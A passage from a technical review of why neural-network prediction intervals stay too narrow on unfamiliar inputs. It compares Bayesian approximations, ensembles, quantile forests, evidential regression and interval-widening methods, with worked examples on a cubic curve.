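In a ReLU network, an observation can be more informative about a distant input than a nearby one. If the network has one hidden layer and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten. A noise-free observation at (1, 0) therefore fixes the function at (10, 0) exactly, although the two inputs are a distance of nine apart. The same observation gives no information about (−1, 0), at a distance of only two, because different hidden units respond on that side. Bias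 terms weaken this pattern, but ordinary distance still doesn't determine how informative an observation is.

Henning and colleagues compared kernels on regression problems with two inputs. One problem had 20 training points in two clusters, and another had 50 on two concentric rings. With a squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty was low near the training points and high elsewhere, including at the centre of the rings and in the space between them. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, uncertainty was not distinctly higher in either of those empty regions.

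They then sampled the posteriors of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through the space of possible weights and records its positions. If the simulation runs long enough, these positions approach samples from the exact posterior. Finite networks of moderate width already showed much the same uncertainty as the infinite one. Since both approaches follow the posterior closely, the prior is the main reason that uncertainty grows so little in regions without data.

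When Henning and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with 500 bump-shaped units, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave high uncertainty at the centre and between the rings, much as the squared-exponential kernel had. Very far from the origin, this network has the same weakness as the relevance vector machine, because its prior places few bumps there. A wider prior on the bump centres moves the problem further out.

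These experiments were small and judged uncertainty by whether it revealed unfamiliar inputs, so they don't show that the ReLU intervals had poor coverage. As in the earlier example of two hypotheses, low uncertainty in a region without data is correct if the data elsewhere are enough to identify the true function.

### Gaps that the approximation closes

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for most large networks, so practitioners approximate the posterior. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions over the weights for the one closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution. Another popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off randomly chosen units at prediction time and treats the variation in the output as uncertainty.

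Foong and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the mean-field approximation and dropout can't represent high uncertainty in some gaps between training clusters. Suppose two clusters lie on opposite sides of the origin, which is common because analysts usually centre their data. Under the mean-field approximation, the variance at any point on the line between them that is closer to the origin than either cluster is at most the sum of the variances at the clusters. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can't exceed about 0.14 at the origin, however wide the gap. With dropout that isn't applied to the inputs, the variance anywhere between two points is at most the larger of the variances at those points. These limits hold for any prior and any training procedure.

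This happens because the output weights are independent. For a given first layer, each unit contributes the variance of its output weight times the square of its signal, and the output variance is the sum of these terms. Each term is a convex function of the input, so the sum is too, and the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points. A posterior can be certain at both clusters and uncertain between them only if errors in different weights cancel at the clusters, which requires correlated weights.

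With exact inference, the same model does give wider intervals in the gap. For an infinitely wide network with one input, one hidden layer, bias terms and unit prior variances, given noise-free observations at −2 and 2, the standard deviation is 0.59 at the midpoint. It is 0.82 at x = 4, which is equally far from the nearest observation, and 3.3 at x = 10. The prior therefore widens intervals less inside a gap than outside the data, which helps to explain why Henning and colleagues were disappointed with it. The approximation can remove even the smaller widening inside the gap.

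Foong and colleagues tested a Bayesian neural network with 50 hidden units on a regression problem with two clusters of data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost the same result, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them.

The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers and enough units, both approximations can match any continuous mean and variance on a bounded region as closely as desired. In their experiments, however, training did not find such solutions. Between the clusters, the exact standard deviation was often about ten times the approximate one, and adding layers didn't help. Even when they started from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty,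 which suggests that the training objective is partly responsible.

The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favorable view of depth. In its one-dimensional example, a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units showed substantial uncertainty in the gap in the data, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while a one-layer network showed little. Depth can therefore help on some problems, but not reliably.

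Overconfidence in gaps causes practical problems. Foong and colleagues used each method to choose 50 new training points from a ship propulsion data set with 14 inputs, always taking the point where the method's variance was highest. The table gives the errors on held-out data for one-hidden-layer networks, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Method | Points chosen by uncertainty | Points chosen at random |
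|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Mean-field inference chose no points from many clusters, including all those nearest the origin, and too many from the outer ones. With four hidden layers, choosing points by uncertainty instead of at random barely changed its error (0.31 versus 0.32), but still cut the Gaussian process's error from 0.16 to 0.05.

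The Laplace approximation, a much older method, fits a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights, using the curvature of the posterior there, and can keep the correlations between weights. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) finds that a version that also treats the network as linear in its weights does far better than mean-field inference in gaps in the training data, although it doesn't scale as well to large networks. The paper also warns that the usual random splits of benchmark data don't adequately test for poor uncertainty estimates in these gaps.

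Common variational methods also describe the weights around only a single good solution, whereas a large network usually has many solutions that fit the training data and behave differently elsewhere. By leaving out the others, these methods underestimate the epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) offers this as the reason they have done worse in benchmarks than ensembles of separately trained networks.

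### How fast should a ReLU network widen?

A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, so far enough from the data in any direction, its output follows a straight line. Uncertainty about the slope of that line makes the standard deviation grow in proportion to distance, and the variance with the square of distance, as in linear regression.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, argue that a standard deviation proportional to distance from the data grows too slowly for classifiers, which assign inputs to categories. The scores that a classifier turns into probabilities also grow in proportion to distance, so the ratio of score to standard deviation settles at a constant, and the classifier can remain confident about inputs unlike any in its training data.

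Their remedy adds an independent Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU units, with bends at every distance from the origin. For a single input variable x, its variance is s²|x|³/3, where s² is a scale that the analyst chooses, so its standard deviation grows as distance to the power 1.5. With s = 1, the standard deviation is 0.02 at x = 0.1, 0.58 at x = 1 and 18 at x = 10. If the analyst rescales the data to lie near the origin, the addition barely affects familiar inputs. It also leaves the average prediction unchanged and works on a network that is already trained.

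In this form, the correction has little effect on only moderately unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply it to the network's internal representations, which can be unusual even when the raw input looks ordinary. On handwritten digits, this cut the false-positive rate of out-of-distribution detection from 24.8% to 3.9%, at a true-positive rate of 95%.

The argument for cubic growth is weaker in regression, which these experiments did not cover. Far from the data, the obvious target for a classifier is equal probabilities for every class, and any variance that grows faster than the square of distance eventually reaches it. A regression model has no such target. Cubic growth makes its intervals needlessly wide if the true relation continues in a straight line, and is still too slow if the relation is exponential.

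The scale s² is hard to set for the same reason as a kernel's length-scale. When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned it only on held-out images like those in the training data, the classifier tended to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Adding artificial noise images to the tuning set helped with unfamiliar inputs but made calibration slightly worse on familiar ones.

### Do larger networks become too certain?

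Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger image classifiers can have less epistemic uncertainty, although one might expect more because they can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, varying the number of units and training images. On handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it was low for large networks with few training images, where they expected it to be highest.

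The low uncertainty also made unfamiliar images harder to detect. For large networks trained on few photographs, epistemic uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images worse than chance. Fellaji and Pennerath couldn't explain why the same happened for small networks trained on many photographs.

They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, which is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, but the variance of a regression model's predictions has no upper limit, so we can't infer the widths of prediction intervals directly from their results.

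*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation and includes a small regression experiment. Kirsch trained networks on four noisy points from a sine curve, divided the networks into ten groups, and compared the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew from one network to 64, disagreement between these averages nearly vanished. The standard deviation of an average of independent networks falls with the square root of the group size, so averages of 64 vary only an eighth as much as single networks. The networks within each group still disagreed, but comparing group averages does not measure that disagreement.

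Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may behave like such a group by averaging many internal predictions. Splitting large image classifiers into smaller sub-models recovered some of the missing uncertainty, which supports this idea, though Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations might also fit. Width alone can't fully explain the missing uncertainty, because exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network keeps the full variance of the corresponding Gaussian process.

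In Kirsch's experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks had lower epistemic uncertainty, but it separated familiar from unfamiliar images slightly better. This shrinkage would not matter to a user who only wants to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but it would be a serious problem for prediction intervals, because the size of the uncertainty sets their width.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds a "conflictual loss" to the training of classifier ensembles to correct the behaviour. It reports that epistemic uncertainty again responds as expected, without reducing accuracy or worsening calibration.

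Larger networks may not have more uncertain predictions than smaller ones. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that many different weights can produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, and a network with spare units can split one unit's contribution among several. Extra units therefore add uncertainty about the weights, but none about the prediction once the data have determined the function. In regression simulations, the variance of the predictions shrank towards zero as the training set grew from 64 to 16,384 points, while uncertainty about the weights remained.

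Rügamer's result applies when the network can represent the true function and the data are enough to identify it. It can't justify narrow intervals for a large network trained on few points, as in Fellaji and Pennerath's most worrying case, or on inputs where functions that fit the data still disagree. Rügamer's simulations used familiar inputs, and Kirsch's regression experiment compared small networks in groups, so neither establishes whether prediction intervals become too narrow on unfamiliar inputs as a single network grows.

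## Why do ensembles, quantile models and trees often stay too narrow?

The most widely used interval methods are simpler than the Bayesian ones above, and none of them compares a new input with the training inputs. Some learn only how much the target scatters. Others train several models and use how much their predictions differ as the measure of uncertainty. Intervals from both kinds can still widen away from the training data, but the amount depends on how the fitted functions happen to continue there.

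Researchers often compare methods on the curve x³, with training inputs between −4 and 4 and noise with a standard deviation of 3 added to the target. At x = 7 the curve reaches 343, so a correct 95% interval runs from about 337 to 349.

### Methods that learn only the scatter

A mean-variance network has two outputs, a prediction μ and a noise variance σ². Training minimises the average, over the training points, of

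½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a variance that is small compared with the squared error. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, which is about 9 for a good fit to the cubic. The loss is averaged over training points only, so the variance output at x = 7 has no direct effect on it.

A ReLU network's predictions eventually follow a straight line as x moves away from the training data. If that line is the cubic's tangent at x = 4, where the height is 64 and the slope is 48, the network predicts 64 + 3 × 48 = 208 at x = 7. If the variance output stays at 9, the interval runs from 202 to 214, and the true value of 343 is 129 above the upper bound.

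The predicted variance can also drift, because many of these networks output its logarithm, which likewise continues in a straight line beyond the training data. If the noise's standard deviation rose from 2 at x = 3 to 3 at x = 4, it would then grow by a factor of 1.5 for every further unit, reaching about 10 at x = 7. If it fell from 3 to 2 instead, it would reach about 0.6. The interval would widen in the first case and shrink in the second, although there is no data at x = 7 in either.

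Quantile regression estimates the two bounds directly. For the upper bound of a 95% interval, the loss is 0.975 per unit that a target lies above the bound and 0.025 per unit that it lies below. The lower bound has these rates reversed. The sum of the two losses, multiplied by 40, is the Winkler score, so quantile regression minimises this score on the training data.

A quantile model's bounds describe the scatter in outcomes but don't account for the model's ignorance about unfamiliar inputs. The driver's recorded drives all started at about eight, so the training loss has no term for a drive at five in the morning. In a neural network with one output per quantile, the curves continue separately outside the data, where they can run parallel, spread apart or cross. Lawal and colleagues sort the outputs of their quantile network so that the lower bound can't exceed the upper one.

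Tree models divide the training inputs into boxes, called leaves, by splitting them at thresholds such as x = 3.8. A quantile regression forest grows many trees, gathers the training targets from the leaves that contain the new input, and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of those targets. Every input beyond a tree's last split falls in its outermost leaf. If that leaf covers the cubic from 3.8 to 4, the interval runs from about 52 to 67 whether x is 4, 7 or 1,000,000. NGBoost, which uses trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation, also gives the same interval for every input beyond the last split.

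Lawal and colleagues show this in predictions of how much heating buildings need. They trained models on buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25% and tested them on buildings with a ratio of 40%. The quantile forest predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, but the observed average was 25.4. The forest's intervals contained the observed value for only 2% of the test buildings. An ensemble of neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted an average of 24.5.

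Holding the prediction constant sometimes works better than extrapolating. Across the seven data sets in that study, the three methods with the smallest point errors under the most severe shift were all tree-based, and their errors were about half those of the neural ensemble. A constant prediction can't keep moving in the wrong direction, as a straight line can. But its error still grows as the true value moves away from it, while the interval stays as wide as it was at the edge of the training data.

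### Ensembles and shared mistakes

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, which an analyst trains separately from different random starting weights. In the usual version, each of the M members outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². With μ̄ as the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

Deep ensembles use Kendall and Gal's formula, with ensemble members in place of posterior samples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, although their lead over approximate Bayesian methods narrows once their members are well calibrated.

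Only the second term can reflect ignorance, and it grows only if the members extrapolate differently. Suppose five members fit the cubic and continue beyond x = 4 with slopes of 46, 47, 48, 49 and 50. At x = 7 they predict between 202 and 214, and the variance of their predictions is 18. Adding the noise variance of 9 gives an interval from 198 to 218. The true value is 343, so the predictions are too low by 135 on average. The interval would reach 343 only if the slopes had a standard deviation of about 23, and nothing in the training data would make them differ that much.

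More varied members might not help. The last straight piece of a ReLU network usually begins inside the data, and its slope is roughly the curve's average slope over that piece. A member whose last bend is at x = 2 would continue with a slope of about 28 and predict 148. If the five members have their last bends at 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, the interval is four times as wide, from 134 to 219, but its upper bound barely changes. Every member predicts too low because the cubic keeps getting steeper. Adding more such members would give a more precise estimate of their disagreement but would not correct this shared error.

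The gap between spread and error also widens with distance. Between x = 7 and x = 10, the standard deviation of the first ensemble's predictions doubles from 4.2 to 8.5, while its average error grows from 135 to 648.

Networks in an ensemble can share errors even on ordinary held-out cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks that replace a slow physics simulation of a car's bumper beam. Nine of them had errors between 2.45% and 2.50% on held-out simulations. On two of the five held-out simulations, those nine made almost the same predictions, with a shared bias. At one point on the beam, the band within two standard deviations of the mean should have covered about 95% of the values but covered only 5%.

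Some analysts leave out the noise term and use only the disagreement among the ensemble's members, which makes the interval narrower still. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests this on satellite-based estimates of forest biomass. A band of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should cover about 68% of the values, but it covered 41.8% with five neural networks and 19.1% with a random forest. Training the networks to output a variance as well was necessary for good calibration but not sufficient.

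### Disagreement that falls as errors grow

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, on inputs progressively further outside the training data. Their networks predict the energy of carbon crystals from the positions of the atoms. Depending on the kind of ensemble, the members differed in their resampled training data, their starting weights, the units switched off by dropout, or when they were saved during a single training run.

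The training data included graphene stretched or compressed by up to 3%. Kurniawan and colleagues then changed the spacing of the atoms by as much as 20% and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations. As the crystals left the range of the training data, disagreement between ensemble members rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble, on graphene, graphite and diamond. SchNet, a newer design, was also overconfident outside the training data, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off too.

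One possible cause is that these networks use hyperbolic tangent units, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Far from the data, many units sit at one of these limits and barely respond to further changes in the input, so the members' predictions stop moving apart. Kurniawan and colleagues found units at their limits in strongly compressed graphene, where disagreement was low. But they also found such units near the normal spacing, inside the training range, so this explanation is incomplete.

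The four ensembles showed little sign of this problem on familiar crystals. Their errors were similar, and their average uncertainties were roughly the right size, apart from some overconfidence when the members were trained on different resamples of the data. The study covered a single element and used uncorrected disagreement between members, so the exact pattern may not carry over to other problems. Still, it shows that low disagreement can't be taken as evidence that an input is familiar.

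Disagreement among an ensemble's members can still help rank predictions by likely error. In Lawal and colleagues' most severe tests, the deep ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65), but they covered only 60% of the true values. An engineer could use such an ensemble to decide which predictions to check first, but not to set a safety margin.

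Researchers who build ensembles for engineering simulations now treat diversity among the members as something to verify. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs is an empirical question. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) calls keeping the members functionally different the main difficulty of the method. Random starting weights and reshuffled data make the members differ enough on some problems, but not in general. The next section covers methods that force the members' predictions to differ.

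### Dropout and its subnetworks

In Monte Carlo dropout, each pattern of switched-off units defines a subnetwork, and the spread of the subnetworks' predictions replaces the disagreement between ensemble members. Foong and colleagues' theorem shows that networks with one hidden layer can produce only a limited spread in gaps in the training data. Two further problems apply more widely.

Training on squared error reduces the spread of the subnetworks' predictions at the training points, even if the target is noisy there. This happens because, as Sicking, Akila and colleagues point out in *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (2021), the subnetworks' average squared error equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. For example, if the target is 10 and two subnetworks predict 8 and 12, their average is exactly right,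 but their average squared error is 4, all of it from the variance.

Outside the training data, the spread depends heavily on design choices. Suppose a network's prediction is the sum of equal contributions from 100 units in the last hidden layer, and dropout removes each unit with a probability of 10% and scales up the rest to compensate. The standard deviation is then 3.3% of the prediction. On the cubic, that is 2.1 at x = 4 and 6.9 at x = 7 if the network follows the tangent from x = 4. With the noise included, the interval at x = 7 runs from 193 to 223. With 1,000 units, the standard deviation at x = 7 would fall to 2.2. This calculation doesn't use the number of training points or their distance from x = 7.

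Raising the dropout rate widens the intervals, but unevenly, and a high rate can harm the fit. When Kurniawan and colleagues tried this on diamond, the uncertainty grew for stretched crystals but barely changed for compressed ones. At a rate of 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

Sicking and colleagues instead train the full network to predict the target, and train each subnetwork so that its prediction differs from the full network's by about the size of the full network's error. On 13 data sets, the method's uncertainty estimates were comparable to those of a five-member deep ensemble, and their quality was somewhat more stable when the test data were shifted. But the subnetworks learn the size of the errors from training points, so their spread elsewhere is again an extrapolation.

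### Deep evidential regression

Ensembles and dropout need several predictions for every input. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a network that estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. It outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a probability distribution over the target's unknown mean and variance. From that distribution,

prediction = γ;

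aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1);

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1)).

The number ν acts as a count of imaginary observations of the mean. If ν is 9, the epistemic variance is a ninth of the aleatoric variance. Averaging over the possible means and variances gives a Student t-distribution for the target, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. The prediction interval comes from this distribution.

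The training loss for a target y is

−log(density of the t-distribution at y) + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α).

The first term rewards a good fit. The second, the regulariser, penalises a large ν or α wherever the prediction misses, with a strength λ that the analyst sets. Both terms use only training points.

Amini and colleagues trained on the cubic between −4 and 4 and found that epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range, as intended. The growth depended on the regulariser's weight, λ. Reducing λ shrank the uncertainty outside the data towards zero, and a large λ inflated it. They also trained a network to estimate distances in about 27,000 photographs of indoor scenes, then tested it on photographs of outdoor driving. Its uncertainty rose about as clearly as that of ensembles and dropout. These results show that the method can detect unfamiliar inputs, but they do not include the coverage of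 its intervals on the outdoor scenes.

In a published reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues conceded that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. They also agreed that the regulariser responds to evidence for a wrong answer, not to a lack of evidence. They defended the method by saying that uncertainty had risen on unfamiliar inputs in their experiments and in similar work by others.

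### What the evidential loss leaves open

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that the loss doesn't determine the epistemic variance. The t-distribution has only three parameters (centre, width and tail weight), but the network outputs four numbers, so different outputs can give exactly the same distribution for the target. With α = 3, for example, all of the following outputs give the interval γ ± 6.3.

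| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 9.09 | 10 |

The first term of the loss is the same for all three rows, so no amount of data can distinguish them through that term. The regulariser always pushes ν towards its smallest value, which makes nearly all of the uncertainty epistemic, whatever the data.

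To find out why the method works anyway, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on the cubic. The networks gave high epistemic uncertainty outside the training range. During training, the regulariser pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to fit the curve. The epistemic output therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. Inside the training range, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was also wrong. The aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, compared with 3 for the true noise, while the width of the t-distribution was close to 3.

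This criticism matters less than it seems for prediction intervals on familiar inputs, because an interval depends only on the total uncertainty, which the data determine where there are enough of them. On unfamiliar inputs, the network has to extrapolate the total too, as an ordinary mean-variance network does.

Meinert and colleagues also repeated the indoor and outdoor photograph test with an ordinary mean-variance network. With longer training, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating the two kinds of scene. This suggests that much of the evidential method's success on this test doesn't depend on its more elaborate loss. A variance output can sometimes respond to unfamiliar inputs without being trained to, though the loss doesn't ensure that it will.

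Other researchers argue that the problem extends beyond this loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the losses proposed for such networks don't reward a faithful report of epistemic uncertainty. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the argument to regression and suggests that this happens because the network predicts a distribution over distributions, but the loss compares it with a single observed number. The paper concludes that learning epistemic uncertainty seems to require a prior, which then influences the answer.

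In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a fresh training set from the same source, and took the spread of their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty that an evidential network should output. In a simulated classification task, the evidential networks' estimates were far from this standard, especially where there were no training data, and changing λ hardly helped. A regression simulation supported the same conclusion.

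Matching that standard would not guarantee coverage. On the cubic, the predictions of networks trained on 100 fresh data sets could all continue near the tangent, and their spread would be as misleading at x = 7 as the ensemble's. The comparison shows that evidential networks fail to reproduce the variation due to limited training data, but it doesn't show whether that variation is large enough outside the support.

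Defenders of evidential methods now mostly present them as useful approximations, a defence that is weaker for prediction intervals. Meinert and colleagues themselves argue that if high uncertainty only triggers a handover to a person, its exact value matters little. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the approach to clicks on search results, acknowledges that training doesn't lead to the right shape of uncertainty and uses early stopping and an added regulariser to get a reasonable proxy.

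Other papers have changed evidential regression itself. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) finds that the network stops learning from points where its uncertainty is very high, and adds a loss term to prevent this. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing medical scans, includes a version in which the four numbers come from a standard Bayesian update of a prior instead of directly from the network. This keeps the four numbers consistent with each other, but the network still supplies some of the update's inputs, which can be wrong on an unfamiliar scan. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* still warns that the epistemic part may not vanish even with unlimited data. Lawal and colleagues' comparison of 12 methods doesn't include evidential regression, so it doesn't show how well that method's intervals cover under the same shifts.

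## Can a network be trained to widen its intervals?

Several methods are designed to widen a network's intervals away from the training data. Some start training with intervals that are too wide, some add artificial training inputs, some spread out the network's weights, and others measure distance from the data. Most of them produce wider intervals on unfamiliar inputs, but the analyst largely decides how much wider, because that depends on a setting that the training data barely constrain.

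### Starting too wide

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *PI3NN*, build a prediction interval from three ordinary networks. The first predicts the target's mean. The analyst shifts its curve up or down until half the training points lie above it, which makes it an approximate median. The second network learns how far the points above the shifted curve lie from it on average at each input, and the third does the same for the points below. The interval is then

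lower bound = f(x) + ν − β l(x);

upper bound = f(x) + ν + α u(x).

Here f is the first network, ν is the shift, u and l are the average distances above and below, and α and β are constants. For a 95% interval, a root-finding search adjusts α until 25 out of every 1,000 training points lie above the upper bound. It sets β in the same way. To change the nominal level, the analyst only has to repeat the search.

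In the cubic example from the previous section, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the points above the median lie 2.4 above it on average. The search gives an α of about 2.46, so the interval extends 5.9 on either side of the median.

Nothing so far makes the interval widen on unfamiliar inputs. To make it widen, Liu and colleagues first train u and l normally and record each network's mean output. They then train both again, starting each network's output bias (a constant added to its final output) at c times its recorded mean, with c = 10, so both start with outputs that are far too large. Training brings the outputs down at the training points, but they can stay high elsewhere because the loss counts errors only at those points.

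Suppose the outputs at x = 7 on the cubic stay ten times too large (c = 10), which makes the half-width there 59. A network that follows the tangent from x = 4 predicts 208, so its interval runs from 149 to 267 and misses the true value of 343. With c = 25, the interval would reach 355 and contain the true value. Near the training points, both values of c would give almost the same intervals, because training removes the excess. Liu and colleagues chose c rather than learning it, and they could not have used held-out data from the training range to determine which value was better.

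The outputs may also fail to stay high, because training can lower the bias, which narrows the intervals everywhere. Liu and colleagues note that their method needs enough of the network's linear pieces to lie outside the data, which nothing guarantees after training. They add that a model with many outputs, such as one that produces images, needs a separate interval for each, and that heavy-tailed noise can make the outer quantiles impractical to learn.

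They measured the widening with a confidence score, which is the average width on the training data divided by the width at the new input, capped at 1. A score of 0.25 means the interval is four times as wide as the training average. In one test, the target was a tenth of the sum of ten cubed inputs, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 5,000 training points had inputs centred on 0, and the 1,000 unfamiliar points had inputs centred on 2. In another test, they predicted the arrival delays of US flights from six inputs, including taxi time and distance. They trained on 18,000 flights from the smallest airports and tested on flights from larger airports, where taxi times and distances tend to be longer.

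| Data | Score with raised bias | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic, training points | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Cubic, unfamiliar points | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Flights, smallest airports | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Flights, small hubs | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Flights, medium hubs | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Flights, large hubs | 0.24 | 0.72 |

The raised bias causes most of the widening. Four other methods scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on every group of flights. One of them, deep evidential regression, scored 0.98 at large hubs, so it hardly widened its intervals there.

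The scores don't show whether the wider intervals contained the true values. On the unfamiliar cubic points, the target averages 14, compared with 0 in training. The best straight-line fit to the training data would predict about 6 there. Its 90% interval would normally extend about 2.1 on either side. A score of 0.28 implies an interval 3.6 times as wide, which would extend about 7.4 on either side. The upper bound would then average 13.4, just below the average target. A network that had learned more of the curve would do better, but its confidence score could be the same.

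### Training on artificial inputs

Another approach is to invent unfamiliar inputs and train the network to be uncertain about them. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, add random noise to the training inputs and train the network to predict a wide distribution for these noisy copies. The standard deviation of the input noise, σx, sets how far the copies lie from the data. A second setting, σy, is the standard deviation the network should output there. Hafner and colleagues hypothesize that uncertainty near the boundary of the data will spread to everything beyond it.

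Some copies land back among the real data, where the two training goals conflict. If the network can output any variance at each input, and the true curve is nearly flat over the distance that the noise moves an input, the variance with the lowest loss is

s² + σy² × γq / (p + γq).

Here s² is the variance of the real noise, p and q are the densities of training inputs and noisy copies at that point, and γ is the weight of the extra loss term. If s = 3, σy = 30 and γ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 30 just outside the data, where p is zero. In the middle of a broad stretch of data, where p and q are about equal, it is 4.2, so the intervals on familiar inputs are 40% too wide. A test on held-out familiar data would show this excess, and a smaller γ or σy would score better, but the test can't show whether 30 is right outside the data.

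Hafner and colleagues tested the method on flight delays, starting with ten labelled flights and repeatedly adding labels for ten more selected by each network. On later flights, networks trained with noisy copies gave much better predicted distributions than those trained without them. The advantage disappeared when all 700,000 training flights had labels, and both kinds of network had an average negative log density of 4.38. The results changed little when the researchers varied the type and size of the input noise. That experiment tested where to put the copies but did not establish how much uncertainty the networks should be trained to give there.

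*Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) reports that noisy copies harm the point predictions. The method did not have the lowest point error on any of 24 benchmark data sets, some of which had the middle third of an input's values missing from training. In a Bayesian network, the uncertainty comes from variation in the predicted mean, so forcing up the uncertainty also disturbs the mean.

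Segonne and colleagues therefore train the mean first, then separate networks for the variance. Their artificial inputs start among the real ones and move step by step to where the estimated data density is lower. At those points, training pushes the predicted variance towards a prior set by the analyst. In a small simulation, artificial inputs close to the data were enough to raise the uncertainty everywhere beyond them.

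In that simulation, Segonne and colleagues set the prior to the highest noise level in the data, so an unfamiliar input gets an interval about as wide as the one for the noisiest familiar input. On the cubic, where the noise is the same everywhere, this rule would not widen the intervals. With the extra uncertainty, the method had the best log-likelihood outright on only two of the 24 data sets, compared with five for the same method without artificial inputs. Segonne and colleagues accept this drawback if the estimates are safer.

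An ensemble can use artificial inputs without a target width. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, sample points uniformly from the whole input space and minimise

average training loss − γ × average variance of the members' predictions at the sampled points.

Four small networks were trained on a wavy curve with two clusters of data. With γ = 3, the intervals widened in the gap between the clusters and to the left of the data but stayed reasonable near the training points. With γ = 10, they were too wide everywhere. An ordinary ensemble stayed overconfident to the left of the data, even with 120 networks.

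Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that doesn't worsen the loss on held-out data. This rule uses data only to limit how much disagreement the analyst can demand before predictions on familiar inputs suffer. Sufficiently flexible networks could disagree outside the data without predicting any worse inside it, and the rule would then allow any γ. The disagreement would grow until half the members predicted the highest possible value and half the lowest. Jain and colleagues scale targets to a bounded range, so that range would then determine the interval width.

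On nine standard data sets, they held out the points with the highest 5% of target values. Their method predicted those points better than a plain ensemble on six of the nine, as measured by negative log density. They also predicted people's ages from photographs, holding out the oldest 10%. The score on that group improved from 1.31 to 1.13, which is still far worse than the −0.23 on familiar photographs. Because they chose the held-out points by target value, some of the held-out inputs may have resembled the training inputs.

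### Where should artificial inputs go?

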